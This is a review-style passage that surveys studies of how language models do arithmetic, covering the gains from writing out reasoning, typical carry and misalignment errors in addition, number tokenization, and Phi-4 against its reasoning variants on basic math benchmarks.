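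Qwen3 gained 46.0 points on multiplication between its two separately trained models, and DeepSeek-V3.1 gained 43.4 points with its parameters unchanged. If separate reasoning training added much beyond the chance to write out the working, Qwen3's gain should be clearly larger. Two pairs from different companies aren't enough to settle the matter, but they suggest that writing out the working accounts for most of the difference.

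The instructions made standard models answer at once, which put them at a disadvantage they don't have in ordinary use. When asked for a long product, a standard model usually writes out partial products and adds them, and DeepSeek-V3 did well that way on Zhang and Graf's five-digit products. The rows with reasoning off therefore measure single-pass arithmetic, and the gap between rows measures what long working adds to it. The study doesn't measure how far a reasoning model beats a standard model that can write a chain of thought.

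Closed models could also have used a hidden calculator. Kreitner and colleagues could not rule this out, so they treat those models' scores as upper bounds. Hidden calculators seem unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the reasoning the models did show looked like written calculation, and a model with a calculator would be very unlikely to get two-thirds of standard deviations wrong. The concern also doesn't apply to open models, and two of these, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, each gained more than 40 points on multiplication.

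### Multiplying without working

GPT-5's minimal setting uses few or no reasoning tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools*, so it shows how a reasoning model calculates when it can't reason. GPT-5 averaged 21 tokens per multiplication at this setting, about enough for the answer and its formatting, so it was doing the arithmetic in a single pass.

GPT-5 did this no better than the standard models. It got 14.2% of the products right, against 15.6% for Llama 4 Maverick, 18.2% for the Qwen3 model without reasoning and 23.2% for Kimi K2. The comparison with Kimi K2 is slightly unfair, because that model averaged 78 tokens per multiplication and only 13 per division, so it probably wrote out some of its products despite the instructions. Division avoids that problem, and GPT-5 did even worse on it, getting 6.6% right against Kimi K2's 21.0%.

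GPT-5 multiplied best with working but was among the worst models without it. These data show no gain from OpenAI's reasoning training in the arithmetic GPT-5 does in a single pass, but they don't rule one out. Its base model, which OpenAI has not released for comparison, may have been even worse. A model whose training rewarded careful working may also do badly when asked for an instant answer.

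Wrong single-pass answers tend to begin with correct digits. GPT-5's wrong products averaged about three correct leading digits, calculated in the same way as for the standard deviations. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, found a similar pattern in much smaller models. They gave five open models, each with roughly one to three billion parameters, a bare product followed by an equals sign and allowed at most ten tokens for the answer. The 16,991 products ranged from one digit by one digit to three by four, and almost half were two by two. The models got between 25.0% and 60.8% right.

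One of them, Qwen3.5-2B, was off by only 1.1% on average when it was wrong, getting the size of the answer about right but some of the digits wrong. When it got the tens digit wrong, that digit still had the correct parity (odd or even) in 92.7% of cases, compared with about 44% for guessing. Bolton and colleagues suspect that the network tracks a digit's parity more robustly than the digit itself. The pattern was weaker in the other Qwen models and absent from the Llama and Gemma models.

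Errors also increased with the length of the calculation. Qwen3.5-2B correctly multiplied 66.6% of pairs of numbers with up to two digits, but only 26.5% of pairs in which both had three. For most lengths, carrying lowered accuracy further. One of the five models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, had extra training in mathematics and scored 50.4%, while a general model from a later generation, with about half as many parameters, scored 60.8%. There is no sign in this comparison that mathematical training improves single-pass multiplication, but the evidence is weak because the two models differ in many other ways.

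### One token for each number

Kreitner and colleagues regard both calculators and long reasoning as crutches, and propose improving what the network can calculate in a single pass. Their method, BitTokens, presents every number to the network as one token. Computers commonly store a number in 64 bits, with one for the sign, 11 for the scale and 52 for the digits. BitTokens gives the network each of these bits as a separate input value, along with the bits of the number's reciprocal, which make division easier. To answer, the network generates a number token and predicts its 64 bits at once.

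The tests used small networks with 117 million parameters, trained from scratch on 30 million problems per task. The network that used BitTokens got 97.8% of multiplications exactly right, compared with 78.4% for a network that received one digit per token and 29.0% for one that received up to three. The BitTokens network matched GPT-5 at maximal effort and did so in one step, though GPT-5 had no such concentrated training. On division, the three networks got 98.2%, 51.4% and 37.9%.

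The method failed on calculations with several stages. For the mean, BitTokens had a log-sMAPE of 53.4%, compared with 97.6% for the network with up to three digits per token. Kreitner and colleagues attribute the gap to the extra steps a network gets from writing a number in pieces, since a network that answers in a single token can't build on digits it has already written.

Results for rival encodings depend heavily on the test. In *FoNE*, Zhou (2026) encodes a number with sine and cosine waves of different frequencies and reports 100% accuracy on more than 100,000 additions, subtractions and multiplications. In the comparison by Kreitner and colleagues, the same encoding got 16.4% of multiplications right. They argue that waves suit addition, but that a network must recover the digits before it can multiply. Their numbers span 29 orders of magnitude, which may explain part of the disagreement.

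A new encoding may not be necessary. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication?* describes a two-layer network that failed completely at multiplication under standard training, but reached 99% accuracy without written steps after one addition to its training. It had learned to store partial products internally and retrieve them later. Poor single-pass multiplication is therefore due at least as much to how developers train models as to what a network can do. Nobody has yet shown that any of these methods works in a large commercial model, which would also have to recognise numbers in ordinary text and write them with suitable precision.

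### Newer models

All eight models are now superseded, and outsiders can't fully repeat the study on OpenAI's current ones, which reject requests for no reasoning.

Models improved at multiplication in *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test by the developer sanand0. In May 2025 no model solved its hardest problem, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In June 2026 GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got 35 out of 35 when multiplying numbers of up to nine digits. The perfect scores could come from better single-pass arithmetic or from hidden working. The answer to the hardest problem may also have been in the models' training data, since eye-catching products like it appear on web pages.

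Ni made a closer comparison in August 2026, using Google's Gemini 3 at its minimal and high reasoning settings. Ni took the problems from Number Cookbook, a collection of basic tasks on whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation, and divided them into problems with ordinary numbers and problems with longer ones. High reasoning raised exact-match accuracy on the longer numbers from 63.4% to 85.0%, but lowered it on the ordinary numbers from 92.5% to 86.4%. It also increased token use from 293 to 6,247 per request.

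Ni concludes that extra reasoning can introduce new errors into calculations that a model already does well. On longer numbers, extra reasoning improved results by 28.7 points on tasks that require carrying out a procedure, such as arithmetic, where written steps should help most. Tasks such as comparing or converting numbers improved by 9.3 points.

Gemini 3 wrote 169 tokens in its visible replies at the minimal setting and 38 at the high one. A bare answer doesn't need 169 tokens, so the model was probably showing some working at the minimal setting. Ni therefore most likely compared short working with long working, which is closer to the choice that users face than a test of single-pass arithmetic would be.

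More reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy. On NumericBench's arithmetic problems, Gemini 3 scored 77.0% at the minimal reasoning setting and 77.2% at the high one. The gain was small because the numbers in these problems are fairly short. Length affects accuracy even in addition, the simplest operation. Vassilvitskii (2026) found that every leading model added less accurately as the numbers grew longer.

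## Adding numbers of up to 100 digits

Vassilvitskii's finding about addition comes from a larger experiment at Google. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave seven systems 10,000 sums each. GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, are standard models. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro can reason at length before answering. The seventh system is Gemini 2.5 Pro allowed to write and run code.

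For each length from 1 to 100 digits, Bie and colleagues drew 100 pairs of random numbers of that length and asked for each pair's sum, adding "Write just the answer." To grade a reply, they removed commas, found the string of digits closest to the correct sum, and counted the reply as right if that string matched exactly. This grading was lenient, because a reply that gave the correct sum and then a different one still earned credit.

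The accuracy of every system without code fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. Models sometimes added longer numbers more accurately than shorter ones. Across all lengths, 17,971 of the 70,000 answers showed at least one of the two main kinds of error, so at least a quarter were wrong. The experiment is less precise about the short sums that most people need, because a model that got all 100 sums right at one length could still have an error rate of up to about 3% there.

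### Shifted numbers and close carries

In a *misalignment* error, the model adds the numbers with one of them shifted sideways. For example, 47 + 86 is 133, but a model that puts the 8 under the 7 adds 470 and 86 and gets 556. Bie and colleagues counted an error as misalignment when at least the first six digits of the answer matched the sum with one number shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

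A *close carry* is a column that adds to 9 or 10, including any carry into it. In 147 + 255, the tens column adds to 10, and a model that misses the carry writes 3 instead of 4 for the hundreds. In 147 + 252, the tens column adds to 9, and a model that carries anyway writes 4 instead of 3. Bie and colleagues looked at the first wrong digit from the left and checked whether it was off by one in the direction a mistaken close carry would produce.

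| Model | Errors that fit one of the two types | Digits per token | Usual shift in misaligned sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 | no consistent direction |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 | 1 place |

The percentages are shares of each model's mistakes, so they don't show which model made the most. Some of the remaining mistakes were answers at least 1.5 times as long as the correct sum, sometimes thousands of digits long.

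Claude Opus 4.1 made mostly close-carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. A misaligned sum tends to be wrong in most of its digits, and a rough estimate will often reveal the error. A sum with one bad carry is harder to catch because it usually differs from the correct answer in only a few digits.

### Digits in groups of three

GPT-5 added more accurately when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, and the gap was clearest for long numbers. Its tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, as Llama 3.1's does, so numbers of other lengths end in a token with one or two digits.

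Bie and colleagues then found that the misalignment rate rose and fell in a cycle of three as the numbers got longer for GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which read digits in threes, but not for the Gemini and Gemma models, which read one digit at a time. (For Claude and Gemini, the researchers inferred the grouping mainly from the token counts that the companies' software returns.) The usual shift of three places also fits this pattern, since it moves a number by exactly one full token.

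The models that read single digits made more misalignment errors in total than those that grouped digits, so these results do not show that grouping makes addition worse overall. Long tokens may help a model keep its place, but less so when a number ends in a shorter token.

### Whether each carry fails independently

Close carries allow a direct test of the formula (1 − p)ⁿ, because we can count the places where a model might make an error. About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close carries. Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 of them, which typically had about 75 digits, and kept only the cases where the model either answered correctly or made a close-carry error.

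If a model has a 1% chance of failing at each close carry, it gets all 15 close carries right with probability 0.99¹⁵, or about 86%. It would get about 97% of 15-digit sums right, which typically have three close carries, and about 82% of 100-digit sums, which have about 20.

Because the researchers chose p for each model to make the formula match its overall error rate on these sums, that match is not evidence for the formula. A better test of the formula is where the first error falls. If failures are independent, the chance that the first error comes after exactly i successes is p(1 − p)ⁱ. For p = 1%, that is 1% at the first close carry and still 0.87% at the fifteenth. If a model became less accurate partway through a sum, its errors would instead cluster in the later columns.

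The observed pattern was often close to the prediction, and closest for Gemma 3 27B. Several of the other models were less likely than predicted to fail at the last close carry. This fits their generally better accuracy on the final digits, where few columns to the right could affect a carry. The test covers only independence between columns of the same sum, so it doesn't show whether a model that misses a carry once would miss it again on a second attempt.

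### How a network estimates a carry

Baeumel and colleagues, who study the internal workings of networks, attributed small models' errors on close carries, as in 147 + 255, to a rule of looking only one column ahead. When that column adds to 9, the model must guess, because the carry depends on the column after it. Only one of the 19 possible column sums, from 0 to 18, forces a guess, so they predicted that the first digit of a three-digit sum would be right 18.5 times in 19, or 97.4%. Gemma-7B got 97.1% and Mistral-7B 94.6%.

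The match is slightly less exact than it looks. The most common sum of two random digits is 9, which occurs 10% of the time, and this lowers the predicted accuracy to 95%. Mistral's accuracy fits that prediction, but Gemma's is higher. The better evidence for the rule is that both models' errors were concentrated in the sums where the next column added to 9. With four numbers to add, the carry can be as large as 3, so more column sums are ambiguous, and accuracy on the first digit fell roughly as the rule predicts.

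Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, replaced the guess with something more gradual. They studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. In their account the network holds a continuous estimate of how much is coming from the right, which they call the carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on, with no carries included. The true carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, Φ is 9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02, so the carry is 1, but Φ is only 0.02 above the point where the carry would change to 0. For 147 + 293, Φ is 13/10 + 10/100 = 1.40, so the carry is also 1, but Φ is much further from that point.

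Wen and colleagues suppose that the network's estimate of Φ contains random noise, and that an error occurs when the noise pushes the estimate across a whole number. They found that off-by-one errors spiked when Φ was near a whole number and were rare when it was halfway between whole numbers. The best-fitting noise had a standard deviation of about 0.05. With that much noise, a model would miss the carry in 147 + 255 about a third of the time and almost never miss it in 147 + 293.

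This account matches what Bie and colleagues saw in much larger models. In a sum of two numbers, Φ for the next digit is between 0.9 and 1.1 exactly when the column adds to 9 or 10. The account also suggests refining their formula, which assigns the same risk to every close carry. If Wen and colleagues are right, a carry with Φ = 1.01 is far riskier than one with Φ = 1.09.

Column sums cause fewer errors than carries. Wen and colleagues trained *probes*, small classifiers that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity, to recover the column sum and the carry as the model represented them. The model wrote 86.3% of digits correctly. Combining the probe's column sum with the true carry gave 96.0% correct digits, while combining the true column sum with the probe's carry gave 90.5%.

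A model can also write a wrong digit while holding information about the right one. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested Gemma 2 2B on a set of three-digit sums, about half of which it got wrong. Their probes recovered the correct first digit from the model's internal activity more than 90% of the time. They think the network holds partial, noisy information about the answer, which the probes refine, rather than a clean copy.

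The noise may start with how networks represent numbers. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* that models from three families encode numbers as combinations of waves, with nearly identical frequencies across families. For instance, a wave that repeats every ten numbers carries the last digit. Models with more precise waves did arithmetic more accurately.

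### Whether training changes single-pass addition

All of this concerns calculation without written steps, which reasoning training could improve. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for such an effect in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, a standard model, by comparing it after supervised fine-tuning and after the later preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Dalton avoided the Think version because its working grew faster than the number of digits and became unmanageably long.

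Each version added numbers of two, four and six digits, once giving only the answer and once working step by step. On the 290 sums that both versions finished under both prompts, the results were:

| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | Answer only | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 86.6% | 89.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 86.9% | 93.1% |

Later training did not change accuracy on single-pass addition. The benefit of writing out steps rose from 2.4 to 6.2 points, but a difference of that size could easily be chance in a sample this small. A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the written working improved. Dalton had each version answer from working that another version had written, and all of them did better with working from the model trained by reinforcement learning. Probes for the carry were about equally accurate before and after that training.

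The percentages overstate the final model's reliability because they leave out sums it never finished, which for a user are failed calculations. Of the 128 six-digit sums, it completed both answers for only 63, against 127 for the fine-tuned version. It often kept working without making progress.

Researchers have also not determined how a network uses the carry it holds. Dalton swapped internal activity between sums that differed in one carry, but across 64 pairs the swap never produced the whole answer that the changed carry should give. Wen and colleagues changed the next digit in Qwen3-4B by pushing activity in the last layer along the direction of a larger carry, but changing one digit that the model is about to write is easier than changing the whole answer.

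### How much the models reasoned

Bie and colleagues don't state what reasoning effort they used in the Google experiment, and their prompt asked for just the answer. A reasoning model can still work privately before it replies, but readers can't tell from the scores how much of that happened. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, reasons at length only when the user turns that on. The researchers also tried several other prompts and found none that helped significantly.

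Even when a study states the reasoning setting, that may not show how much a model reasoned. *TaxoBench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems find and organise research papers, ran models at their lowest and highest settings. GPT-5.5 averaged no reasoning tokens at the lowest and 4,091 at the highest, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro generated about 10,000 at both. The Google study is therefore good evidence that reasoning models fail at long addition when people ask for it in the ordinary way, but it can't show that they fail when they reason fully.

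GPT-5 scored 98.4% on addition at maximal effort in the tests by Kreitner and colleagues, which is consistent with the Google result because those sums had at most 15 significant digits, far fewer than most sums in the Google test. The errors also differed in kind. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), an earlier version of the study, gives GPT-5 an average log-sMAPE of 100.0% on addition at maximal effort, against 93.7% at minimal. Shifting the larger number by one place in a single sum would have lowered the maximal-effort average by about 0.2 points, so it is very unlikely that GPT-5 made this mistake in any of the 500 sums. It was the most common mistake in the Google test.

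Long addition remains hard with reasoning switched on, though. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 with thinking enabled, usually on 200 sums at each length. They describe accuracy on numbers of c digits with a formula that has two adjustable constants:

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function. The formula gives the probability that random errors in q different directions, each growing in proportion to c, together stay below a threshold. The constant r sets the amount of noise. Accuracy stays near 100% for short numbers and then drops quickly.

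The formula fitted Flash and R1 well. Gemini 2.5 Pro was erratic, perhaps because it used different methods at different lengths. Raju and Netrapalli then gave the models a fixed procedure: list the digits of both numbers, reverse the lists, add the digits in pairs, carry from left to right and reverse the result. This time all three models followed the curve. For Flash and R1, the fitted constants imply roughly these accuracies:

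| Model | Instructions | 10 digits | 20 digits | 30 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Add the numbers | 90% | 49% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Follow the procedure | over 99% | 79% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Add the numbers | 93% | 45% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Follow the procedure | over 99% | 95% | 67% |

R1's gain at 20 digits is large for a model that already reasons at length. Reversing the digits makes carries move in the direction the model writes, and listing the digits one by one makes misalignment less likely. Evidently R1 did not reliably choose such a careful method on its own. Newer models have since replaced these and may choose better methods.

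Raju and Netrapalli also report that (1 − p)ⁿ fits their data badly. This seems to contradict Bie and colleagues' finding, but they tested the formula only on close carries, after setting other errors aside. A misalignment spoils the whole answer at once, so its effect can't build up column by column as the effect of close carries can.

### Adding by running code

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system that could run code, stayed near the top at every length because it usually wrote a short Python program to do the sum. It still made some errors, sometimes because it didn't use the tool and sometimes because it miscopied the program's result.

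Code also helps when the calculation is part of a larger problem. In *FinanceReasoning* (2025), a test on financial questions, DeepSeek-R1 planned the solution to each problem and Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned the plan into a program. Together they eliminated 91.7% of the numerical calculation errors and answered 87.8% of the questions correctly. Most of the remaining errors were not in the arithmetic.

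## Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning on basic arithmetic

Writing out the steps helps most when the numbers are long. On the shorter calculations that most people need, some of the strongest evidence points against reasoning training. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested 53 models on 14 basic tasks in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*. Phi-4, a standard model from Microsoft, solved more of the problems than either of the two reasoning models Microsoft built from it, and used about a sixteenth of the tokens.

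### How Microsoft turned Phi-4 into a reasoning model

Microsoft made Phi-4-reasoning by fine-tuning Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model it had already tuned to follow instructions. The fine-tuning used more than 1.4 million problems with solutions written by o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI (Abdin, Agarwal et al., 2025, *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*). Comparing Phi-4 with Phi-4-reasoning therefore shows what the added training changed, as long as both run under suitable conditions.

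Phi-4-reasoning had few easy questions with short solutions in its training data, which matters for simple sums. Abdin and colleagues filtered out questions that Phi-4 already answered well and kept those at the edge of its ability, preferring problems that take several steps. The training data came to 8.3 billion tokens, or about 5,900 per example. Microsoft also raised the maximum length of text the model could handle from about 16,000 tokens to 32,000, to make room for the reasoning.

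A second model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, then went through a short round of reinforcement learning on mathematics, with about 6,000 problems and eight attempts at each. The main part of the reward depended on length as well as correctness. A correct answer earned the full 1.0 at any length up to 25,600 tokens, so the model lost nothing by using thousands of tokens on a problem it could solve in a few hundred. The score for a wrong answer rose with length, from −1.0 for a very short answer to −0.5 for one of 3,702 tokens or more.

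Reasoning training greatly improved Phi-4's performance on difficult math problems. Phi-4-reasoning scored 63.1% on the 2025 AIME and Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 78.0%, both more than 50 points above Phi-4.

### Fourteen tasks and their results

Srivastava and colleagues' test, LLMThinkBench, covers adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing, finding an absolute difference, comparing two numbers, sorting a list, finding its largest or smallest number, counting its odd or even numbers, and finding its mean, median or mode. Software generates new problems for each evaluation, so a model can't have memorised them. The numbers are integers between −1,000 and 1,000. Lists contain 8, 16, 32 or 64 numbers, except in multiplication, where they contain 2, 4 or 8. Each open model answered 42,000 problems.

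The models were prompted to put the final answer in a box and could write out steps first. Phi-4 usually did, so this compares two models that can both use a chain of thought.

Some of these basic arithmetic tasks are harder than they sound. Adding 64 numbers takes 63 additions, so at an error rate of 0.5% per addition, only about 73% of the sums would be correct. The product of eight numbers from this range typically has about 21 digits.

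The table gives the results for Phi-4 and for its smaller sibling Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters and also has a reasoning version.

| Model | Accuracy | Followed the instructions | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (standard) | 78.92% | 97.46% | 379 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 72.23% | 96.21% | 6,066 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 69.54% | 88.89% | 6,781 |
| Phi-4-mini (standard) | 54.55% | 95.02% | 292 |
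| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 70.16% | 89.56% | 3,172 |

One passage in the 2025 preprint attributes the 69.54% to Phi-4-reasoning, but the tables consistently assign it to Phi-4-reasoning-plus. With this many problems, chance can't explain the 6.7-point gap between Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning.

The smaller Phi-4-mini gained almost 16 points from reasoning training, more than twice what Phi-4 lost. Srivastava and colleagues also present Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-14B as a matched pair, in which the reasoning model leads by 23 points, but the two models come from different generations and have different base models. The two Phi pairs are better evidence, and they show effects in opposite directions.

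### The Overthinking Score

Srivastava and colleagues combine accuracy and length in a single number. They first convert a model's average token count T into an efficiency E between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest averages among the models tested:

E = 1 − (T − Tₘᵢₙ) / (Tₘₐₓ − Tₘᵢₙ)

The Overthinking Score is the harmonic mean of E and the accuracy A:

O = 2AE / (A + E)

A higher score is better, despite the name. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and efficiency, which stays close to the lower of the two values, so a model with 90% accuracy and 10% efficiency scores only 0.18.

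Phi-4 scored 0.863 and Phi-4-reasoning 0.352. The score formula implies efficiencies of about 0.95 and 0.23, so most of the gap came from the difference in token use. If Phi-4-reasoning had answered every question correctly at the same length, its score would have risen only to 0.378. Phi-4-mini also scored higher than Phi-4-mini-reasoning (0.697 versus 0.646), although the reasoning version solved far more problems.

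That ranking may suit a company that pays for every token and can tolerate errors, but the accuracy column is more useful to someone who needs correct figures. *Overthinking* in this sense is mainly a matter of cost. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), which includes a test on simple questions, likewise describes it as heavy computation that keeps users waiting.

The score is also unfair to open models. Srivastava and colleagues report that GPT-5 at low effort averages 19 tokens per answer, but elsewhere they give GPT-5 an average of 992. The smaller number probably leaves out hidden reasoning tokens, whereas the count for Phi-4-reasoning includes all its reasoning tokens.

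### Where Phi-4-reasoning lost accuracy

The most direct explanation for the 6.7-point gap is that Phi-4-reasoning calculates worse than Phi-4, but other kinds of error could also account for the whole gap. Srivastava and colleagues found that 47% of reasoning models' errors were calculation errors. If that share held for Phi-4-reasoning, about 13 of the 28 points it lost would come from calculation errors and about 15 from other causes.

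Srivastava and colleagues gave some of the models a calculator and the ability to run Python. Llama 3.3 70B, a standard model from Meta, improved by 14.8 points and Phi-4 by 4.2, but Phi-4-reasoning improved by only 2.3. A calculator should have prevented most simple calculation slips, so either most of Phi-4-reasoning's errors had another cause or it used the tools badly. Bad tool use is plausible, since models of this size often wrote faulty tool requests.

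Long working doesn't seem to cause the mistakes either. When Srivastava and colleagues told Phi-4-reasoning to answer in as few tokens as possible, it used an average of 2,235 tokens instead of 6,066, but its accuracy fell from 72.23% to 68.34%.

Much of the extra text was repetition. Asked to add 45, 78, 23, 91, 67, 34, 89 and 12, Phi-4 added them one after another and reached 439 in 272 tokens. Phi-4-reasoning took 4,837 tokens to reach the same total, because it checked each addition, went through the whole chain again and then regrouped the numbers for a third check. Srivastava and colleagues read about 5,000 responses from 24 models and labelled the main pattern in each long one. Of Phi-4-reasoning's long responses, they labelled 41% as redundant checking and 18% as the model contradicting itself. Unlike redundant checks, which only add tokens, contradictions can turn a right answer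 into a wrong one.

Some of Phi-4-reasoning's answers may have been cut off before they finished. Srivastava and colleagues report that reasoning models' answer lengths cluster in two places, with peaks at the token limits, which suggests that some answers ran until they reached the limit. If, for example, a tenth of Phi-4-reasoning's answers ran to 32,000 tokens and the rest averaged 3,200, the overall average would be 6,080, very close to the actual average, and the unfinished answers would more than account for the accuracy gap with Phi-4. The true share of unfinished answers isn't known.

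Formatting explains little of Phi-4-reasoning's lower score, since it followed the formatting instructions almost as often as Phi-4. It could explain why Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored lower still, since that model followed them 7 percentage points less often than Phi-4-reasoning. The parser that extracts the answers looks first for the box and then for phrases such as "the answer is", so an unboxed answer can still count. In a manual check of 500 responses, it extracted the answer 98.7% of the time. Most of the failures came from contradictory answers or from answers buried in thousands of tokens, which are more likely in long responses. When the parser couldn't read an answer, the paper's text excludes it from the accuracy figures, but the published procedure counts it as wrong.

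The settings may also have put the reasoning models at a disadvantage. According to the model card, Microsoft's *Phi 4 reasoning*, users must set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, to 0.8, and should begin with a fixed message telling the model to work through a thought section before its solution. Srivastava and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1 for every model, and their published prompts contain only the task and the answer format. A low temperature makes a model more likely to get stuck repeating itself. Using the recommended temperature and message, Abdin and colleagues found that the plus version scored 84.9% on a standard test of following instructions, against 62.3% for Phi-4. The order was reversed in LLMThinkBench, though the instructions in the two tests differ.

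The overall figure is an average over 14 tasks, so each task is worth about 7 points, and very poor results on one task could account for the whole gap. Across all models, accuracy was lowest on the statistical tasks, at 64.7%, and highest on finding the largest or smallest number, at 81.2%. The mode task is a plausible source of lost points. If the lists were drawn at random as stated, about three-quarters of them contain no repeated number. Textbooks often say that such a list has no mode, but the reference answer is the entire list, because every number ties for most frequent. A model that answers "no mode" is therefore marked wrong even if it made no calculation error.

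Phi-4-reasoning was the worse choice under these test conditions, but the evidence does not show that the training damaged the model's arithmetic. Testing that would require a rerun with Microsoft's settings and separate results for each task.

### Answers cut off at 1,024 tokens

Srivastava and colleagues also ran the reasoning models with a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. Phi-4-reasoning's score fell from 72.23% to 53.48%, Phi-4-reasoning-plus's from 69.54% to 44.33%, and Qwen3-14B's from 86.52% to 35.18%. The limit would not have affected most of Phi-4's answers, which averaged 379 tokens.

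With the limit in place, the two larger Phi reasoning models averaged 1,013 and 1,022 tokens per answer, so the limit must have cut off nearly all their answers. About half still counted as correct. The parser must often have found the right number in unfinished text, probably because the model had already reached it and was still checking. Some of the other answers would have been correct with a higher limit.

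These scores measure the effect of cutting a model off at a token limit, so they are weak evidence of how well it does arithmetic. They still matter to anyone who sets a limit to control costs. The models didn't shorten their working to fit, and nothing in the fine-tuning that Abdin and colleagues describe trained them to. The training examples averaged about 5,900 tokens, close to the length of Phi-4-reasoning's response to a basic calculation when it had no limit.

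Phi-4, a standard model, reaches its answer early, so it can still answer a short sum correctly under an output length limit that causes a reasoning model to fail on the same sum.

### From minimal effort to high

Srivastava and colleagues then varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's models, using 100 problems per task. Their results include no minimal-effort setting for the o-series models, which always reason.

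| Model | Minimal | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84% | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| GPT-5 mini | 90% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| GPT-5 nano | 52% | 93% | 94% | 96% |
| o3 | – | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| o3-mini | – | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| o4-mini | – | 95% | 95% | 95% |

In the abstract of the 2026 version, Srivastava and colleagues report zero accuracy gain from low to high effort for both families. That is accurate for the o-series, but the GPT-5 models gained between one and three points. These gains matter more for reliability than their size suggests, because GPT-5 mini's error rate fell from about 6% to 3% and GPT-5 nano's from about 7% to 4%. GPT-5's one-point gain could be chance.

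Accuracy improved by far the most between minimal and low effort. GPT-5 nano rose from 52% to 93%, so a small amount of reasoning corrected most of its errors.

GPT-5 had little left to gain above the low effort setting, and its remaining errors were probably concentrated in a few kinds of problem. The reported spread around its average of 97% is 15 points, close to the largest possible for that average, which implies that it did almost perfectly on most problem types and very badly on one or two. Products of eight numbers are an obvious candidate, since they should make up about 2.4% of all the problems and GPT-5 got 2.7% wrong. With tools its accuracy rose to 99.23%, so a calculator could fix most of the errors that remained at higher effort. The result also shows that a strong model can usually work out the intended task, including the mode task, so flaws in the questions lowered its score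 by less than one point.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90% with a reasoning budget of 128 tokens, 82% with 6,554, 71% with 12,979 and 89% with 19,405. At 6,554 tokens, accuracy, the rate of following instructions and the average length of the visible reply were all about a tenth lower than at 128, as would be expected if about a tenth of the replies came back empty. At 12,979, all three were 15% to 21% lower than at 128. Missing replies explain the dip better than worse arithmetic from longer reasoning does.

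### Why long multiplication gave a different result

GPT-5 gained more than 80 points on multiplication in the tests by Kreitner and colleagues, but only 13 points between minimal and high effort in LLMThinkBench. The two results are compatible, mainly because the tests left different amounts of room for improvement. At minimal effort, most of the products in Kreitner and colleagues' tests were too long for GPT-5 to get right, but it already scored 84% in LLMThinkBench, where most problems involve three-digit numbers.

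The studies also differed in how much working they allowed at the lower settings. With reasoning off, the models that Kreitner and colleagues tested had to calculate in a single pass, but Srivastava and colleagues allowed visible working, and models used it. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 389 visible tokens with its thinking disabled and scored 92%, and no reasoning budget raised that above 93%. Once a model has written out the steps of a short calculation, further hidden reasoning adds little. GPT-5 nano averaged only 65 visible tokens at minimal effort, which may be why it gained so much from reasoning.

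Kreitner and colleagues compared GPT-5's lowest and highest reasoning-effort settings, so the gain they measured includes the step from minimal to low effort, where nearly all the improvement in LLMThinkBench occurred. The LLMThinkBench results are no evidence that low effort would be enough for multiplying two 15-digit numbers, which takes far more written steps than adding eight small ones.

Model size matters less. GPT-5 nano and Phi-4-mini are small models that started from low scores and gained a lot, while Phi-4 had less to gain because it already solved four problems in five. Qwen3-14B has about as many parameters as Phi-4 and scored 86.52% with 3,608 tokens per answer, so Phi-4 wasn't too small to benefit from long working.

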